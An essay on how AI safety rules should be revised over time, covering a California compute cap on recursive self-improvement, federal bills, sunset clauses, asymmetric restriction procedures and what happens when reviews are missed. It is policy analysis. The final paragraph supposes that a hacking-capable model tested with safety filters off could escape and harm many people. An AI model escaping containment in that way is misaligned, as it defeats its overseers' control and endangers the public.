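The state would revise limits much faster under the newest bill. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a limit on the share of computing power that five leading developers could devote to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Developers would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust both limits every quarter, and independent evaluators would verify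 the companies' monthly reports.

Quarterly reviews make sense for a cap like this, because a fixed share permits more work as a company grows. Suppose the cap is 20% and a company's total computing power grows fivefold a year. To keep the amount available for self-improvement constant, the office would have to cut the share by about a third each quarter, to 13.4%, 8.9%, 6% and then 4%. It might reasonably allow some growth instead, but it would have to decide that openly.

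The bill would also demand a lot of an office that mainly responds to disasters. The office would need staff who can tell whether a computing job is safety research or self-improvement, and many jobs could plausibly be either.

### The federal bills

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three major proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.

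The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. At the recent rate, the time horizon of the best models would grow about eighteenfold in that time. A new regulator needs time to hire people and write rules, but Congress could reduce the risk from the delay by making simple duties, such as incident reports and access for evaluators, effective immediately.

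A weaker federal law could also prevent states from correcting their own rules. For this reason, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubts that Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have been better than nothing. But a developer may have to follow several versions of the same rule if California, New York and Illinois, the three states covered in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), each update their definitions separately.

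### Planned adaptation and sunset clauses

*Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) found few programs that both plan to revise their rules and produce the knowledge needed to do so. One was the US program for limiting fine particles in the air, which combines scheduled reviews with research on how the particles affect health.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain that SB 53 is meant to generate evidence for later policies. But the legislature doesn't have to respond to that evidence or to the Department of Technology's advice.

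The air quality program also shows that an agency can miss its deadlines. In 1977 Congress ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its standards by the end of 1980 and every five years afterward. The agency did not revise the particle standard until 1987. It completed the next revision in 1997, after the American Lung Association sued and a court set a deadline. A review deadline is therefore stronger if outsiders can sue when an agency misses it.

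A sunset clause goes further by ending a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), Jacob Gersen argues that temporary laws can help legislators correct mistakes by making them review the law once they know more. In *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), Rebecca Kysar criticizes temporary laws for giving lobbyists and politicians repeated opportunities to bargain. Her examples are tax breaks, but an AI company could also lobby for weaker rules at every renewal.

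The more serious problem with putting an end date on a safety rule is that protection ends if the legislature does nothing. In July 2023, a US program for securing dangerous chemicals against terrorists expired because Congress had not renewed it. The government lost its power to inspect about 3,200 high-risk facilities, although nobody had shown that the facilities had become safe. It makes more sense to put the end date on a permission. For example, a developer's approval to test hacking agents without safety filters could expire after six months, while the rule requiring approval stayed in force.

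### Speed, legitimacy and capture

An agency can change a rule faster than a legislature and usually knows more about the subject, but voters have less control over it. Courts may also block a rule that stretches the agency's powers. In January 2022, the Supreme Court blocked an emergency rule that would have required about 84 million workers to get vaccinated against COVID-19 or take regular tests, finding that Congress had probably not given the workplace safety agency such broad authority. An AI law should therefore state clearly which numbers and measures the agency may change, for what purpose and within what limits.

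Frequent changes also make planning harder. A training run can last for months, so the rules might change before it ends. The regulator could let the developer finish the run under the old reporting rules but apply new safety limits before anyone uses the model. That would protect most of the investment without exempting a dangerous model.

Regulatory capture is possible under any arrangement. The SB 1047 draft would have reserved one of the five seats on the supervising board for the AI industry. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) describes a proposed ballot measure under which regulated companies would have funded a new commission, mainly through fees and assessments of up to 0.5% of their California revenue. Such funding protects an agency from budget cuts by the legislature. It is less dangerous than having companies directly pay auditors they choose, because a company can't withhold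 an assessment when it dislikes a decision.

Politicians can also put pressure on evaluators. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the federal center for AI safety, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This does not show that anyone changed a finding. But if the center's tests could tighten or loosen a rule, politicians who controlled its staff would in effect control the rule. Publishing the test results and the agency's reasons would make interference by either side easier to notice.

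### Quick to tighten, slow to loosen

A rule that is too lax for six months can allow harm that nobody can undo, while one that is too strict for six months mainly costs money and delays useful products. This is the case for asymmetric procedures. Let *p* be the probability that a suspected danger is real, *H* the harm that a temporary restriction would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the restriction if it isn't. Restricting the model is worthwhile when

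p > C / (C + H)

If an unnecessary restriction costs $20 million and a necessary one prevents $180 million in harm, the regulator should impose the restriction once the probability that it is needed exceeds 10%. By the same calculation, the regulator should lift it only when that probability falls below 10%, which usually takes more evidence than it took to justify the restriction.

California already has a procedure for changing rules quickly. An agency can adopt an emergency regulation after a review of about ten days. The regulation lasts 180 days, and the agency can renew it twice, for 90 days each, while it completes the ordinary rulemaking process. An AI agency could use the same approach to lower a compute threshold or restrict a model's access to critical systems.

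The main argument against making restrictions easier to impose than to remove is that unnecessary rules accumulate. A regulator that acts whenever a danger is 30% likely will be wrong seven times in ten. If it can restrict models in ten days but needs 18 months to remove a restriction, most of the restrictions in force could soon be mistakes. Large companies could bear the cost of complying more easily than their smaller rivals, and might even welcome it.

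The law on appliance efficiency forbids the Energy Department to weaken a standard at all. That protects efficiency gains from political changes, but it also makes mistakes hard to correct. An emergency rule with an expiry date avoids this problem, since the agency has to justify the restriction again or let it end. The agency would also need a faster way to correct obvious errors, such as a test failure caused by a software bug.

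Delay also reduces safety in ways the simple calculation can leave out. If a restriction keeps a model from security teams that would use it to fix software flaws, *C* includes the attacks they would have prevented. Asymmetry is therefore easier to justify for a model's most dangerous uses than for all of its uses.

### What happens if nobody does the review?

The choice of default matters most when an agency misses a review deadline. If a law lets a developer release a model unless the regulator objects, the developer can go ahead without the review, whereas an approval system like the one in the MONITOR Act makes the developer wait.

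Congress has used a default restriction before to push a slow agency to act. In 1984 it told the EPA to set treatment standards for hazardous wastes and banned burying any listed waste without a standard by May 1990. This gave industry as much reason as environmental groups to want the standards finished. The agency issued the last set on time, but it had to work quickly, and in 1992 a federal court struck down parts of that set.

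A default restriction has other weaknesses. An official who opposes AI could block a model by leaving the review unfinished, and a government shutdown or staff shortage could have the same effect. A developer might have to withdraw a product that hospitals depend on even though nobody suspects a fault. Courts and legislators would then face pressure to grant exemptions, and companies might come to expect them.

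The restriction should therefore depend on who missed the review and what is at risk. If the developer failed to supply the evidence, it should lose the permission until it does. If the agency is late, the developer could continue existing low-risk uses but not add new tools, customers or permissions. Tests of a model that can attack outside systems with its safety filters off should stop in either case, because few people depend on the tests and an escape could harm many.
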